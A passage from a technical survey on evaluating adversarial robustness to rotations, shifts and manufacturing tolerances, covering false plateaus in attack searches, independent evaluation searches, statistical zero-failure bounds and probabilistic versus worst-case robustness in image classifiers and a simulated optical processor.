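The clearest false plateau in a parameter box comes from Barbany's tests with the usual rotations and shifts, which have three parameters. The attack was an evolution strategy, which starts from the untransformed image, tries a random change to the best setting so far, and keeps the change if it does more harm. The changes get larger after a success and smaller after a failure. On networks trained on the worst of ten draws, accuracy under this attack was 96.82% after both 10 and 100 queries, but only 87.16% under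 the 775-point grid.

Results for ordinary networks in the same tests suggest that the problem was the search. Their accuracy under the evolution strategy was 37.61% after 10 queries and 37.87% after 100, so the attack was no stronger with ten times the budget. Ten random draws lowered accuracy to 27.19%, and the grid found a failure on every digit. Barbany suggests that the worst settings usually lie near the edges of the box, where a search centered on its current best setting seldom samples.

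Random draws can also produce a false plateau when the box has many parameters. In Roy and colleagues' 32-parameter box, the worst error found by random sampling grew little between 64 and 1,000 draws, although targeted searches found far larger errors.

Most of the evidence on restarts comes from work on pixel changes, particularly on logit pairing, the family of penalties that includes adversarial logit pairing (ALP). *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that ALP raised ImageNet accuracy under a gradient attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. According to Brendel and colleagues, the best outside test of ALP later measured 0.6% accuracy.

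Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, went on to test the cheaper penalties from the same work, which need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing pushes the network's raw outputs for different ordinary images towards each other, and logit squeezing keeps the raw outputs small. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the researchers first looked for a better step length and number of steps, and then added restarts:

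| Network | 40 short steps, one start | 200 long steps, one start | 200 long steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, the better settings removed 32 points and the restarts another 34. Neither would have been enough alone, and the full test took two million gradient steps per digit. Adversarial training lost only 7 points in total. The restarts still changed one conclusion, because the network with ALP did better than plain adversarial training with one start but worse with 10,000.

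Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual digits, which shows $q$ directly. They marked the loss at which the correct label has a probability of 0.1. Above that loss, one of the other nine digits must be more probable, so the network is certainly wrong. On some digits, only a small share of the runs exceeded that loss. If one run in 1,000 succeeds on an image, ten restarts will miss the failure 99 times out of 100.

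Steps and restarts need separate curves, because accuracy can level off with more of one and still fall with more of the other. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps. Mosbach then tested the same network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. That test used 1,000 images, so sampling error could explain a point or two of the drop, but probably not all of it.

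Brendel and colleagues measured the effect of repetition more systematically. Their attacks lost about 4% of their performance when run with one setting instead of eight, and 15% to 19% when also run once instead of five times.

Discrete searches also reach false plateaus. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, attacked language models by replacing words with synonyms and plotted each search's success rate against the number of queries. Random search started well and then fell behind. TextFooler, a guided search that was then among the strongest, also started well but levelled off. A best-first search, which can return to options it had passed over, was ahead of both after a few hundred queries. With 2,000 queries per film review, an ordinary classifier kept 73.1% accuracy under random search, 70.2% under TextFooler and 49.9% under the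 best-first search. An evaluator who took TextFooler's plateau for convergence would have overestimated the classifier's accuracy under attack by at least 20 points.

A plateau is therefore a reason to change the search method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that close relatives of the same gradient attack are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends attacks with a substantially different strategy. No single replacement is best in every setting. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) compared several gradient-free searches, and the one that did best in the easier settings did worst in the hardest.

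The shape of the curve helps in choosing what to try next:

| Shape of the curve | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Loses as much or more with each doubling | Many failures remain, with failure fractions around one over the budget | Ten times the budget |
| Random draws: falls, then stays level over several doublings | Any remaining failures fill much less of the box than one over the budget | A grid or DIRECT on the surviving inputs |
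| Gradient attack: level after a few restarts | The remaining inputs are robust, or the climb stalls on them from every start | Random draws at the same cost, then other step lengths |
| Level in steps, still falling in restarts | Each run stops at a nearby peak | More restarts with fewer steps |
| Straight line on two logarithmic axes | Many inputs have tiny failure fractions | A longer run, since the line does not show where it will end |
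| Rises with the budget | The points come from separate runs, or the test keeps only the highest-loss setting | A single run that logs every first failure |

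## Testing with a search the model was not trained against

Giving the training attack more queries makes a test stronger only if the attack can reach the remaining failures. If it cannot, the evaluator needs an independent search, which looks for failures by a different method. The fullest test of this idea in a parameter box is a 2026 study of simulated optical hardware, in which a search found errors up to three times as large as the worst error in 200 random tests.

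### What a larger budget cannot fix

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD, the usual gradient attack on pixels, against networks trained to resist small pixel changes. They ran it for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value reached by Auto-PGD, a search that halves its step size when progress stalls and returns to the highest-loss point found so far. Auto-PGD also reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget they tried. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

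A gradient attack can also fail because of the loss it maximises. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant made the attack work much better, although it changes none of the network's labels. S-PGD has the same weakness, because it calculates the gradient for the angle and the shifts from the gradient for the pixels. If the pixel gradient is zero, every run ends where it began. S-PGD avoids this failure if it minimises the margin instead, as DIRECT does.

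Random sampling eventually finds any failure region, but when the transformation has many parameters, it can take far more draws than is practical.

### Choosing the search

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) works through the evaluation checklist of Carlini and colleagues, which includes the rule that a test should not rely only on attacks used in training. A new seed or more restarts does not satisfy the rule, because the method stays the same:

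| Search used in training | Same method, larger budget | Independent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-k | More draws, or more evenly spread ones | Grid or DIRECT in a small box; gradient ascent or coordinate ascent (changing one parameter at a time) in a large one |
| S-PGD | More steps, more restarts | Grid or DIRECT; random draws; evolutionary search |
| Evolutionary search | Larger groups, more rounds | Gradient ascent; corners of the box; failures found on other networks |

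Croce and Hein built their test, AutoAttack, on this principle. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD that maximize different losses, a different gradient attack, and a search that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Those classifiers were trained against pixel changes, and AutoAttack does not search a parameter box, so only the principle applies to parametric transformations.

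The independent search should get at least as many queries, counting backward passes, as the training attack would get in the same test. If both get the same number, any extra failures the independent search finds are due to its method, not a larger budget. If it finds fewer failures, that is little evidence about the network, because the independent search may be weaker.

The independent search may also contain a mistake. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations using the same budget of forward and backward passes, and scored each by how close it came to the best result from all of them together. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A faulty independent search would seem to confirm an inflated robustness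 figure. One quick check is to run the search first on an undefended network, where a small grid can show how many failures it ought to find.

A search's default settings can also make it weak. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned these settings against earlier defences, so they may work badly on a new one. The evaluator should therefore tune the search, preferably on images outside the test set, then fix the settings and compare several networks or searches using a known amount of computation.

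Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, chose a combination of pixel attacks using 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others. The combination's gap to the best result from the whole pool of attacks was less than 0.4 percentage points larger on the new networks than on the original 17.

If a team chooses a penalty weight or a stopping point by the network's accuracy under the independent search, the network has in effect adapted to that search, and the final test needs a different one.

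### Combining the results input by input

The final figure should count an input as correct only if it survives every search. If search $j$ checks the set of settings $A_j(x)$ on image $x$, the combined accuracy of $m$ searches is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\theta \in A_1(x_i)\,\cup\,\dots\,\cup\,A_m(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(T(x_i;\theta)) = y_i\big].$$

Accuracy under several searches combined can be much lower than accuracy under the strongest single search. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, random draws break 300 and a gradient attack breaks 250, with 100 images in both groups. The separate accuracies are 70% and 75%, but together the searches break 450 images, so the combined accuracy is 55%.

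The training attack stays in the combination because it may find failures that the others miss. The result is still an upper bound on robustness. Scionis and colleagues measure each attack against the best result from their whole pool, so a perfect score means only that no attack in the pool did better.

### A simulated optical processor with 32 tolerances

The networks in the optical study learn to solve differential equations, for example to predict the pressure of a fluid seeping through porous material. Much of their computation consists of Fourier transforms, which a lens performs on light passing through it, so an optical processor might run the networks quickly and with little energy. But a manufactured processor would differ slightly from its design, and the networks' error would depend on those differences.

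Roy and colleagues simulated a processor with four optical layers, each with eight tolerances. The tolerances cover the alignment and focus of the optics, the blur between neighbouring pixels of the component that shapes the light, and how well that component blocks light. A device is one setting of these 32 parameters, plus small fixed manufacturing errors. One device processes every input, so the search looks for one setting that raises the average error, whereas an image attack chooses a separate setting for each image. The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true solutions, as a percentage of the true solution's size.

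The experiments covered four tasks: the porous-material problem (Darcy), a swirling fluid, a fluid-filled cavity with a moving lid, and a heat exchanger. Six training methods, each run with five random seeds per task, produced 120 models. The first method used only the small manufacturing errors and kept the 32 parameters at the centre of the box. The second, box training, drew a new random device for every batch. The third added smoother optical masks to box training. The other three continued training the box-trained networks on more random devices, on a mix of random and searched devices, or with a technique that looks for weights that can change slightly with little harm.

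The test compared random devices with a combination of five searches. Differential evolution keeps a group of settings and combines them to make new ones. Gradient ascent took 30 steps from each of eight starting points. No network had been trained against the other three, which were random corners of the box, coordinate ascent that flips one parameter at a time between the ends of its range, and the evolutionary search CMA-ES.

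Every search chose its worst device on 64 test inputs, and Roy and colleagues then measured that device's error on the remaining inputs. The study's main result is the ratio

$$R_N = \frac{e(z_{\text{search}})}{\max_{i=1,\dots,N} e(z_i)},$$

where $e$ is the error on the remaining inputs, $z_{\text{search}}$ is the device that the searches found, and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are random devices. The comparison slightly favours random testing, because the maximum in the denominator comes directly from the inputs used for scoring. A ratio of 2 means that random testing reported half of the error that the search found.

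For $N=200$ the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 3.10 across the 120 models, with a median of 1.79. For $N=1{,}000$ it ranged from 1.06 to 2.71, with a median of 1.63, so in every model the searched device was worse than all 1,000 random ones. This was also true when only the three searches absent from training were used.

The 1.08 and the 3.10 both come from the cavity task, where the error measure counts a uniform shift in the predicted pressure as a mistake even though pressure in a closed cavity has no fixed zero. With the shift removed, the cavity ratios for 200 devices fell to between 1.07 and 2.15. The largest ratio on the other tasks was 2.95.

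### Random testing with the same budget

The searches used 16,256 evaluations per model and random testing used 1,000, so part of the gap could have come from their larger budget. Roy and colleagues therefore gave random testing the same 16,256 evaluations on 24 models, one for each combination of task and training method. The 16,256 figure omits the gradient search's backward passes, which numbered only 240, or 1.5% of the total.

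| Devices tested | Searched error divided by theirs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 16,256 uniform random devices | 1.21–2.26 | 1.53 |
| 16,256 evenly spread devices (Sobol' sequence) | 1.19–2.16 | 1.50 |
| 16,256 random corners of the box | 1.00–1.90 | 1.16 |

Spreading the devices more evenly made almost no difference. Testing at the corners gave an error within 10% of the one the search found for eight of the 24 models, including all four trained with the parameters fixed at the centre. For most of the heat-exchanger models, the corners gave a much lower error than the search.

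Roy and colleagues also drew 100,000 random devices for one box-trained model on each task. The worst random device had only 47% to 68% of the error found by the search, depending on the task. For the Darcy model, a single gradient run of 30 steps found the device with 5.77% error, while the worst of 16,256 random devices had 3.52% error.

A simple calculation shows why extra draws help so little. Suppose that each of $D$ parameters, scaled to run from −1 to 1, adds its own amount $g_j z_j$ to the error. The worst device then exceeds the average error by the sum of all the $|g_j|$. For random devices most of these contributions cancel, and the highest of $N$ draws exceeds the average by roughly $\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln N}$ times $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. If all the parameters matter equally, the worst device's excess is larger by a factor of

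$$\sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln N}}.$$

With 32 parameters, the factor is 3.0 for 200 draws and 2.0 for 100,000, so using 500 times as many draws closes only part of the gap. With three parameters, it is about 1 at 200 draws. The formula is only a rough guide because the real error is not a simple sum. Among the box-trained models, the measured factor at 1,000 draws ranged from 2.0 to 5.4, compared with a predicted 2.6.

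### Networks that trained on random devices

Box training followed by a test on random devices is matched evaluation, since both draw from the same distribution. The Darcy results show how the two tests differ. Each figure is an error averaged over five seeds:

| Training method | Ideal device | Worst of 200 random | Searches absent from training | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters fixed at the centre | 1.58% | 7.58% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
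| Random devices (box training) | 2.46% | 2.95% | 5.27% | 5.96% |
| Box training, smoother masks | 3.02% | 3.62% | 6.09% | 6.99% |
| Box training, then more random devices | 2.31% | 2.76% | 4.84% | 5.57% |
| Box training, then random and searched devices | 2.03% | 2.45% | 4.02% | 4.35% |
| Box training, then robustness to weight changes | 2.20% | 2.96% | 4.81% | 5.09% |

After box training, the search found a device with an error of 5.96%, compared with 2.95% for the worst of 200 random devices and 2.46% for the ideal device. An engineer who tested only random devices would conclude that manufacturing differences hardly matter.

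Box training still made the networks more robust. Compared with keeping the parameters at the centre, it cut the searched error by 44% and the error under random testing by 61%, so random testing exaggerated the benefit of training on random devices. The ratio $R_{200}$ rose from 1.35–1.49 to 1.88–2.14 on Darcy, and from about 1.35 to about 2.7 on the heat exchanger. This fits the argument that training removes the failures a random test finds most easily, although the gap in percentage points stayed about the same on Darcy.

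Random testing also hid the benefit of one training method. On the worst of 200 random devices, further training for robustness to weight changes looked no better than box training alone (2.96% against 2.95%). Under search, it was better by almost a full percentage point (5.09% against 5.96%).

The worst devices were defective in only some respects. For the box-trained networks examined on three of the tasks, the searched device had the least blur between pixels and the poorest blocking of light in all four layers, and its alignment was nearly perfect. Roy and colleagues suggest that the networks had adapted to typical imperfections and so did poorly on an unusually sharp device, but they did not test this directly. About one random device in 65,000 has all eight blur and blocking parameters in the most harmful quarter of their ranges. Corners can also miss such a device, because a corner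 puts every parameter at an end of its range and so never has perfect alignment.

### Training on searched devices

The mixed method used a random device in about half of the batches. In the other half, it used a device found by two gradient steps from a random start, a short version of the gradient search in the test. The resulting networks had a lower searched error than those from the other five methods in all 20 combinations of task and seed. Compared with further training on random devices alone, the mixed method reduced searched error by an average of 22% on Darcy, 13% on the swirling fluid, 44% on the cavity and 16% on the heat exchanger.

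The networks could have achieved this by learning to defeat the gradient search. That is unlikely, because the mixed method again had the lowest error in all 20 cases under the three searches not used in training. Its advantage on Darcy was similar under those three searches (4.02% against 4.84%) and under the full set (4.35% against 5.57%).

The gradient search was still the strongest attack on the Darcy networks trained this way. An evaluator who used only the held-out searches would have reported 4.02% and missed the 4.35% found by the gradient search. Held-out attacks are therefore useful for checking whether an improvement is specific to the training attack, but the final figure should come from all the attacks together.

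The mixed method takes roughly twice as much computation per training step as box training, and Roy and colleagues did not equalise the computation across methods. The mixed method also did not make random testing reliable. On Darcy, the error found by search for these networks was still 1.71 to 1.88 times the worst error among 200 random devices.

### Searching for the quantity that matters

A search finds bad settings only for the quantity it maximises. For the heat exchanger, an engineer might care about the error in the average pressure rather than over the whole field. For one box-trained model, the device with the worst field error had a smaller average-pressure error than 297 of the 1,000 random devices. A new search that maximised the average-pressure error found a device whose error was 5.4 times as large as that device's and 2.45 times the largest among the random devices.

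The choice of search can decide whether a model passes a test. For 11 box-trained heat-exchanger models, none of 1,000 random devices had an average-pressure error above 1%, but the targeted search found one that did. In image classification, the equivalent mistake is to maximise the cross-entropy loss when the reported metric is accuracy.

### Limits of the optical study

Roy and colleagues built no hardware and chose representative tolerances rather than measuring them on a real device. The results depend on that choice. Reducing every tolerance to a quarter of its value lowered $R_{200}$ for the nine models tested from 1.43–2.36 to 1.04–1.31.

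The simulation for the main result also held the small manufacturing errors fixed. When Roy and colleagues drew new errors, the setting the search found remained at least as bad as the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models. The four exceptions were all cavity models trained with the mixed method. In those four, the search had partly fitted its device to one set of manufacturing errors.

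The models predict continuous fields, so an error ratio of 2 cannot be converted into points of robust accuracy. All inputs also share one device, so the average error is a smoother target than the label of a single image. The matched-budget test used only one seed per combination, and the run of 100,000 devices covered only four models.

The error found by a search is only a lower bound on the worst error. Differential evolution and CMA-ES were still finding worse devices when their budgets ran out. Roy and colleagues calculated a guaranteed upper bound for two Darcy models. When they shrank the box to 0.5% of its normal width, the bound was within 9% of the highest error found, but for the full box it was more than 600 million times the highest error found.

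### Why one kind of search is not enough

Gradient search worked far better on the optical processor than on image rotations and shifts. On three of the four optical tasks, a single gradient search came within 3% of the highest error that any method found on the box-trained networks. The difference may arise because the optical error is averaged over 64 inputs, which smooths out bumps in the loss that would trap a search on one image. Or it may arise because the optical processor has more parameters, which makes random draws less effective. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

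The best search also varied within the optical study. Coordinate ascent, which stalled early on the box-trained networks, found the worst device for 13 of the 20 models trained with the parameters at the centre. On the cavity, no single method was consistently best.

Small details of a search matter too. In an early version of the study, the gradient run started exactly at the centre of the box, where the gradient for the alignment parameters is zero, so the search had no direction in which to change them. Starting from a slightly shifted point fixed this.

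An evaluator can decide how to divide the queries among several searches by trying them on a small set of tuning images. At each step, Scionis and colleagues give the next queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query. Their combinations use only 100 or 200 queries on some attacks and several thousand on restarts of others. Under the same rule, an evaluator searching a parameter box would start with random draws, a few gradient runs and the corners of the box, add a grid if there are only two or three parameters, and then give the remaining queries to the search that is still breaking new images.

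## What random sampling can and cannot establish

A random test measures accuracy on angles and shifts that arrive at random, but it can miss failures that a targeted search finds. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image scored 92.35% on one random transformation per image and 69.17% under a grid search. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to report the first kind as though it were the second.

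### An unbiased estimate of how often a model fails

If a finished network fails on $s$ of $N$ settings drawn at random from the parameter box for one image, then $s/N$ is an unbiased estimate of the failure fraction $p$, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals $p$. This holds even if the network trained on random draws from the same distribution, because the test draws are new and the network is fixed. The estimate becomes too optimistic if a team uses the same draws to choose the best of several networks and to score it, because the choice favours a network that happened to do well on those draws.

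Testing one random transformation on each of 10,000 images estimates the average accuracy under random transformations with a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

A worst-of-10 test estimates the average over images of $(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the chance that the network mislabels a given image at one random setting. This average is the chance that the network labels an image correctly at ten independent random settings. It would be the right figure for a machine that photographs each part from ten unrelated angles and needs every label to be right.

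### The zero-failure bound

When all $N$ draws succeed, the estimate $s/N$ is zero, but $p$ may still be positive. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of passing all $N$ draws, $(1-p)^N$, has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation is good for large $N$, and the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. If the true failure fraction were above $p_{\max}$, a run without failures would happen less than one time in 20.

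| Draws, all correct | Upper limit on $p$ | A failing block of that size in the CIFAR-10 box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 38 degrees by 3.8 pixels by 3.8 pixels |
| 59 | 4.95% | 22 degrees by 2.2 pixels by 2.2 pixels |
| 100 | 2.95% | 19 degrees by 1.9 pixels by 1.9 pixels |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 8.6 degrees by 0.9 pixels by 0.9 pixels |

An image that survives a worst-of-10 attack may still fail on a quarter of the parameter box. Robust accuracy requires that fraction to be zero, and no number of random draws without a failure can establish that.

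The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the formula to runs with some failures. It is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing $s$ or fewer failures in $N$ draws is 5%. With 3 failures in 100 draws, the estimate is 3% and the upper limit is 7.6%. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the zero-failure limit to about $3.7/N$. Roy and colleagues use this version for the 0.37% limit they give for each optical model whose 1,000 random devices all stayed below the searched error. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu, 2025) also proposes hypothesis testing to assess probabilistic robustness before deployment.

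### The 59-run rule from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers call the same formula Wilks' formula. They simulate a plant 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and take the largest output as a 95/95 limit, meaning that with 95% confidence at least 95% of all possible outputs lie below it. A single run falls below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so all 59 do so with probability $0.95^{59} = 4.8\%$. With 58 runs the probability is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% allowed. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Covering 99% of outputs with the same confidence takes 299 runs.

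A 95/95 limit allows one outcome in 20 to lie above it. That is acceptable to engineers who need only the 95th percentile to meet a criterion, but the limit does not establish that every outcome meets it. In the optical study, a targeted search found average-pressure errors above 1% in 11 heat-exchanger models that had passed the 59-run test at that threshold.

### Thousands of images at once

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, so applying it only to the images that survive a large test can be misleading. Suppose that all 10,000 test images fail on 30% of the box. Each passes ten random draws with probability $0.7^{10} = 2.8\%$, so about 280 images survive. For each survivor, the formula gives an upper limit of 25.9% on the failure fraction, which is below the true value of 30%.

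For a limit to hold for all the images at once, the 5% error probability must be divided among them. With no failures in $N$ draws on each of $n$ images, the limit becomes $1-(0.05/n)^{1/N}$. For 10,000 images this is about $12.2/N$, so reaching the same limit takes about four times as many draws per image. Ten draws would give a limit of 70%, which is too high to be useful, and 1,000 draws would give 1.2%. The same correction over 120 models raises Roy and colleagues' limit to 0.78%, even if the limit is one-sided.

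### Robustness to most settings

Some researchers make the failure fraction itself the goal. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an input as robust if the network fails on at most that share of the perturbations. The resulting score is

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = P\big(p(x) \le \rho\big).$$

At $\rho = 0$, ProbAcc($\rho$) equals the robust accuracy, apart from inputs that fail only at isolated settings. On the test set from earlier sections, with 700 images at $p=0$, 200 at $p=0.01$ and 100 at $p=0.2$, the same network has an average accuracy of 97.8% under one random transformation, a ProbAcc(0.05) of 90%, and a robust accuracy of 70%.

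A worst-of-$N$ result supports a claim of this kind directly. Images with $p \ge \rho$ pass $N$ draws with probability at most $c = (1-\rho)^N$, so if $A_N$ is the expected accuracy under worst-of-$N$, the share of images with a failure fraction below $\rho$ is at least

$$\frac{A_N - c}{1 - c}.$$

Worst-of-10 accuracy on that test set is 89.2%, so at least 87.9% of the images fail on less than a fifth of the box. The true share is 90%. For a tolerance of 1%, $c$ is 0.904 and the bound is negative, so ten draws establish nothing at that tolerance.

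The number of draws also limits how small a tolerance a test can check. Robey and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image to measure average accuracy. If the same 100 draws decide whether an image meets a 1% tolerance, an image that fails on 2% of perturbations passes about 40% of the time, because the draws include at most one failure.

One way to train for robustness to most perturbations is to minimize the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of them, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. With ten random draws and $\rho = 0.1$, the worst tenth of the sample is a single draw, so the training loss is the same as in worst-of-10 training. Worst-of-10 training can therefore count as training for robustness to most perturbations.

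### The case for the average

Adversarial training treats every setting in the box as equally important, however rare. Robey and colleagues argue that this reduces networks' accuracy to guard against a few rare events. Changes caused by weather, camera mounts and loose screws are not chosen to make a network fail, and a failure that fills a millionth of the box may never occur in a product's lifetime.

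An example with two classes of points in $d$ dimensions shows how requiring robustness to every perturbation can reduce accuracy. Each class is spread around its own center, and a perturbation can move a point by up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction. Only movement along the line between the centers affects the classification, and when $d$ is large, nearly all random perturbations are almost perpendicular to that line. A classifier that is allowed to fail on the worst 1% of perturbations then loses almost no accuracy, while one that must withstand all of them still loses accuracy however large $d$ is.

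This advantage depends on the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, as for the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring the worst 1% of perturbations reduces the movement that matters to about 4% of $\varepsilon$. With three dimensions, the reduction is only to about 88%. For a parameter box with one angle and two shifts, robustness to 99% of the settings may therefore be nearly as hard to achieve as robustness to all of them, at least for failures as simple as these.

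The measured drop in clean accuracy from worst-case training is also largest for pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues report 94.38% accuracy on clean images for ordinary training, 93.82% for their method and 84.38% for training against PGD. Engstrom and colleagues found that worst-of-10 training on rotations and shifts did not reduce clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Worst-case training for one kind of change can reduce average performance on another. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, trained networks against increasingly large pixel changes and found that the networks' answers became steadily less stable under random rotations. They chose random rotations and shifts over worst-case ones because the random ones are closer to what occurs in practice.

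The advantage of average-case training is clearest when the test noise matches the training noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 networks trained by 13 methods. Their CIFAR-10 results include a network trained on uniform random pixel noise and one trained against PGD:

| Test | Trained on random noise | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.17% | 83.83% |
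| Random noise of the training size | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Random noise four times as large | 70.48% | 94.85% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 46.34% |

The noise rows count only images that the network labels correctly without noise. Multiplying by the clean accuracy gives a rough score over all images. For noise of the size used in training, that score is about 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the other. The noise-trained network is therefore the better choice for someone who expects exactly that noise, even though AutoAttack defeats it on every image.

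Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that training against the worst case gives probabilistic robustness "for free" and that there may be little need for separate methods. Their conclusion depends on excluding images that the network misclassifies without any noise. Robey and colleagues count all images, and their method beats PGD training by 88.55% to 82.32% at a 1% tolerance. Dividing each figure by clean accuracy reverses the order, with roughly 94% for their method and 98% for PGD training. Excluding the misclassified images is reasonable for studying how noise changes a network's answers, but those errors affect users too.

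Average accuracy can rise slightly while worst-case accuracy falls much more. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for adversarial images with a noisy gradient method and give slightly less weight in training to the images with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their method raised accuracy under the largest random noise they tested from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%, and lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. They attribute the drop to the lower weight on extreme cases, but accuracy under the attack was 32.15% without the weighting, so the different search is more likely the cause.

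### Between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, think that most people want something between the two extremes. They define a scale with a single number $q$, using the loss $L$ at a random setting:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the highest loss. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 99% of the box and 5 on the remaining 1%. The value is 0.15 at $q=1$, 3.2 at $q=10$ and 4.8 at $q=100$. Ten random draws all miss the high-loss 1% about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.1 for every $q$.

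Rice and colleagues measured this effect on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and small crops. They compared 500 random draws with a guided sampler that moves through the box in random steps and increasingly favours settings with a high loss. On an ordinary network, the two methods nearly agreed at $q=1$, where random draws gave 0.450 and the sampler 0.444. At $q=1{,}000$, random draws gave 3.87 and the sampler 4.89, and the highest loss found was 5.63. On a network trained on random transformations, random draws at $q=1{,}000$ gave 1.30 and the sampler 1.71.

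The sampler took 20 steps for every value it kept, so it used far more evaluations than the random test, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, random draws give poor estimates of any quantity that depends mainly on rare settings, even if that quantity is less strict than the worst case.

### When the worst setting matters

The argument for the average assumes that each input meets a new random setting, but a physical unit's setting stays fixed. A camera mounted seven degrees off tilts every picture it takes by the same amount. Roy and colleagues describe a manufactured optical device's place in the tolerance box as "unknown rather than random". Even if 1,000 random devices all meet a specification, the 0.30% limit on the failure rate allows 30 defective units in a production run of 10,000, and each would exceed the specification for as long as it is in use. A manufacturer that can replace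 30 units may accept this, but an operator with one unit in a power station may not.

The $N$ in the zero-failure formula has to count independent conditions. Low evening sun, for example, shifts the colors of every frame that a vehicle records for an hour. A thousand frames from that hour are close to one draw from the box of color changes, so an evaluator cannot use $N = 1{,}000$.

An attacker needs only one setting that works and can keep trying. If an image has a failure fraction of 0.3%, the zero-failure formula implies that an attacker who knows nothing about the network and submits 1,000 random versions has a 95% chance of success. An attacker who knows the network, or can learn from its outputs, may need far fewer attempts.

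Finally, deployment may not follow the distribution used in the test. Let $f$ be the density of settings in the test and $g$ the density in use, and let $M$ be the largest value of $g/f$ anywhere in the box. Then

$$p_{\text{use}} = \int_{\text{failures}} g(\theta)\,d\theta \;\le\; M\int_{\text{failures}} f(\theta)\,d\theta = M\,p.$$

Suppose a test draws angles evenly from a 60-degree range, but the angles in use are spread evenly over only 6 degrees of that range. Then $M$ is 10, and a limit of 0.30% becomes 3%. If every input in use has the same angle, no finite $M$ exists and the random test gives no guarantee. The noise-trained network in the table above shows a mild case of mismatch. When the noise was four times as large as in training, its rough score over all images fell to 66%, while the PGD-trained network still scored 80%.

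Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* by searching an allowed set of perturbation distributions for the most harmful one. They prove that accuracy under this distribution lies between worst-case accuracy and ordinary probabilistic accuracy, and that it equals worst-case accuracy if the set includes distributions that always pick the same perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes, accuracy was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under the distribution they learned, and 0.00% under AutoAttack, again counting only images the network classified correctly before any change.

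The learned distribution comes from a search that may have missed more harmful ones, so 76.29% may be too high. With 12 components instead of 7, the figure fell to 73.11%. A version that adapted only to the image's label gave 64.88%, even though the version that gave 76.29% could adapt to both the label and the image, and so should have done at least as much harm.

A guarantee that covers every setting removes the need to choose a distribution. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) gives this as a main benefit of worst-case analysis for general-purpose algorithms, because users don't have to work out which inputs matter for their application. The same reasoning applies to a network whose developers do not know where others will use it.

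## Reporting how far an attack is from converged

A published robust accuracy is usually a single number. To judge it, a reader needs enough detail about the attack's search to estimate how much further a better search might lower the accuracy.

### What to report

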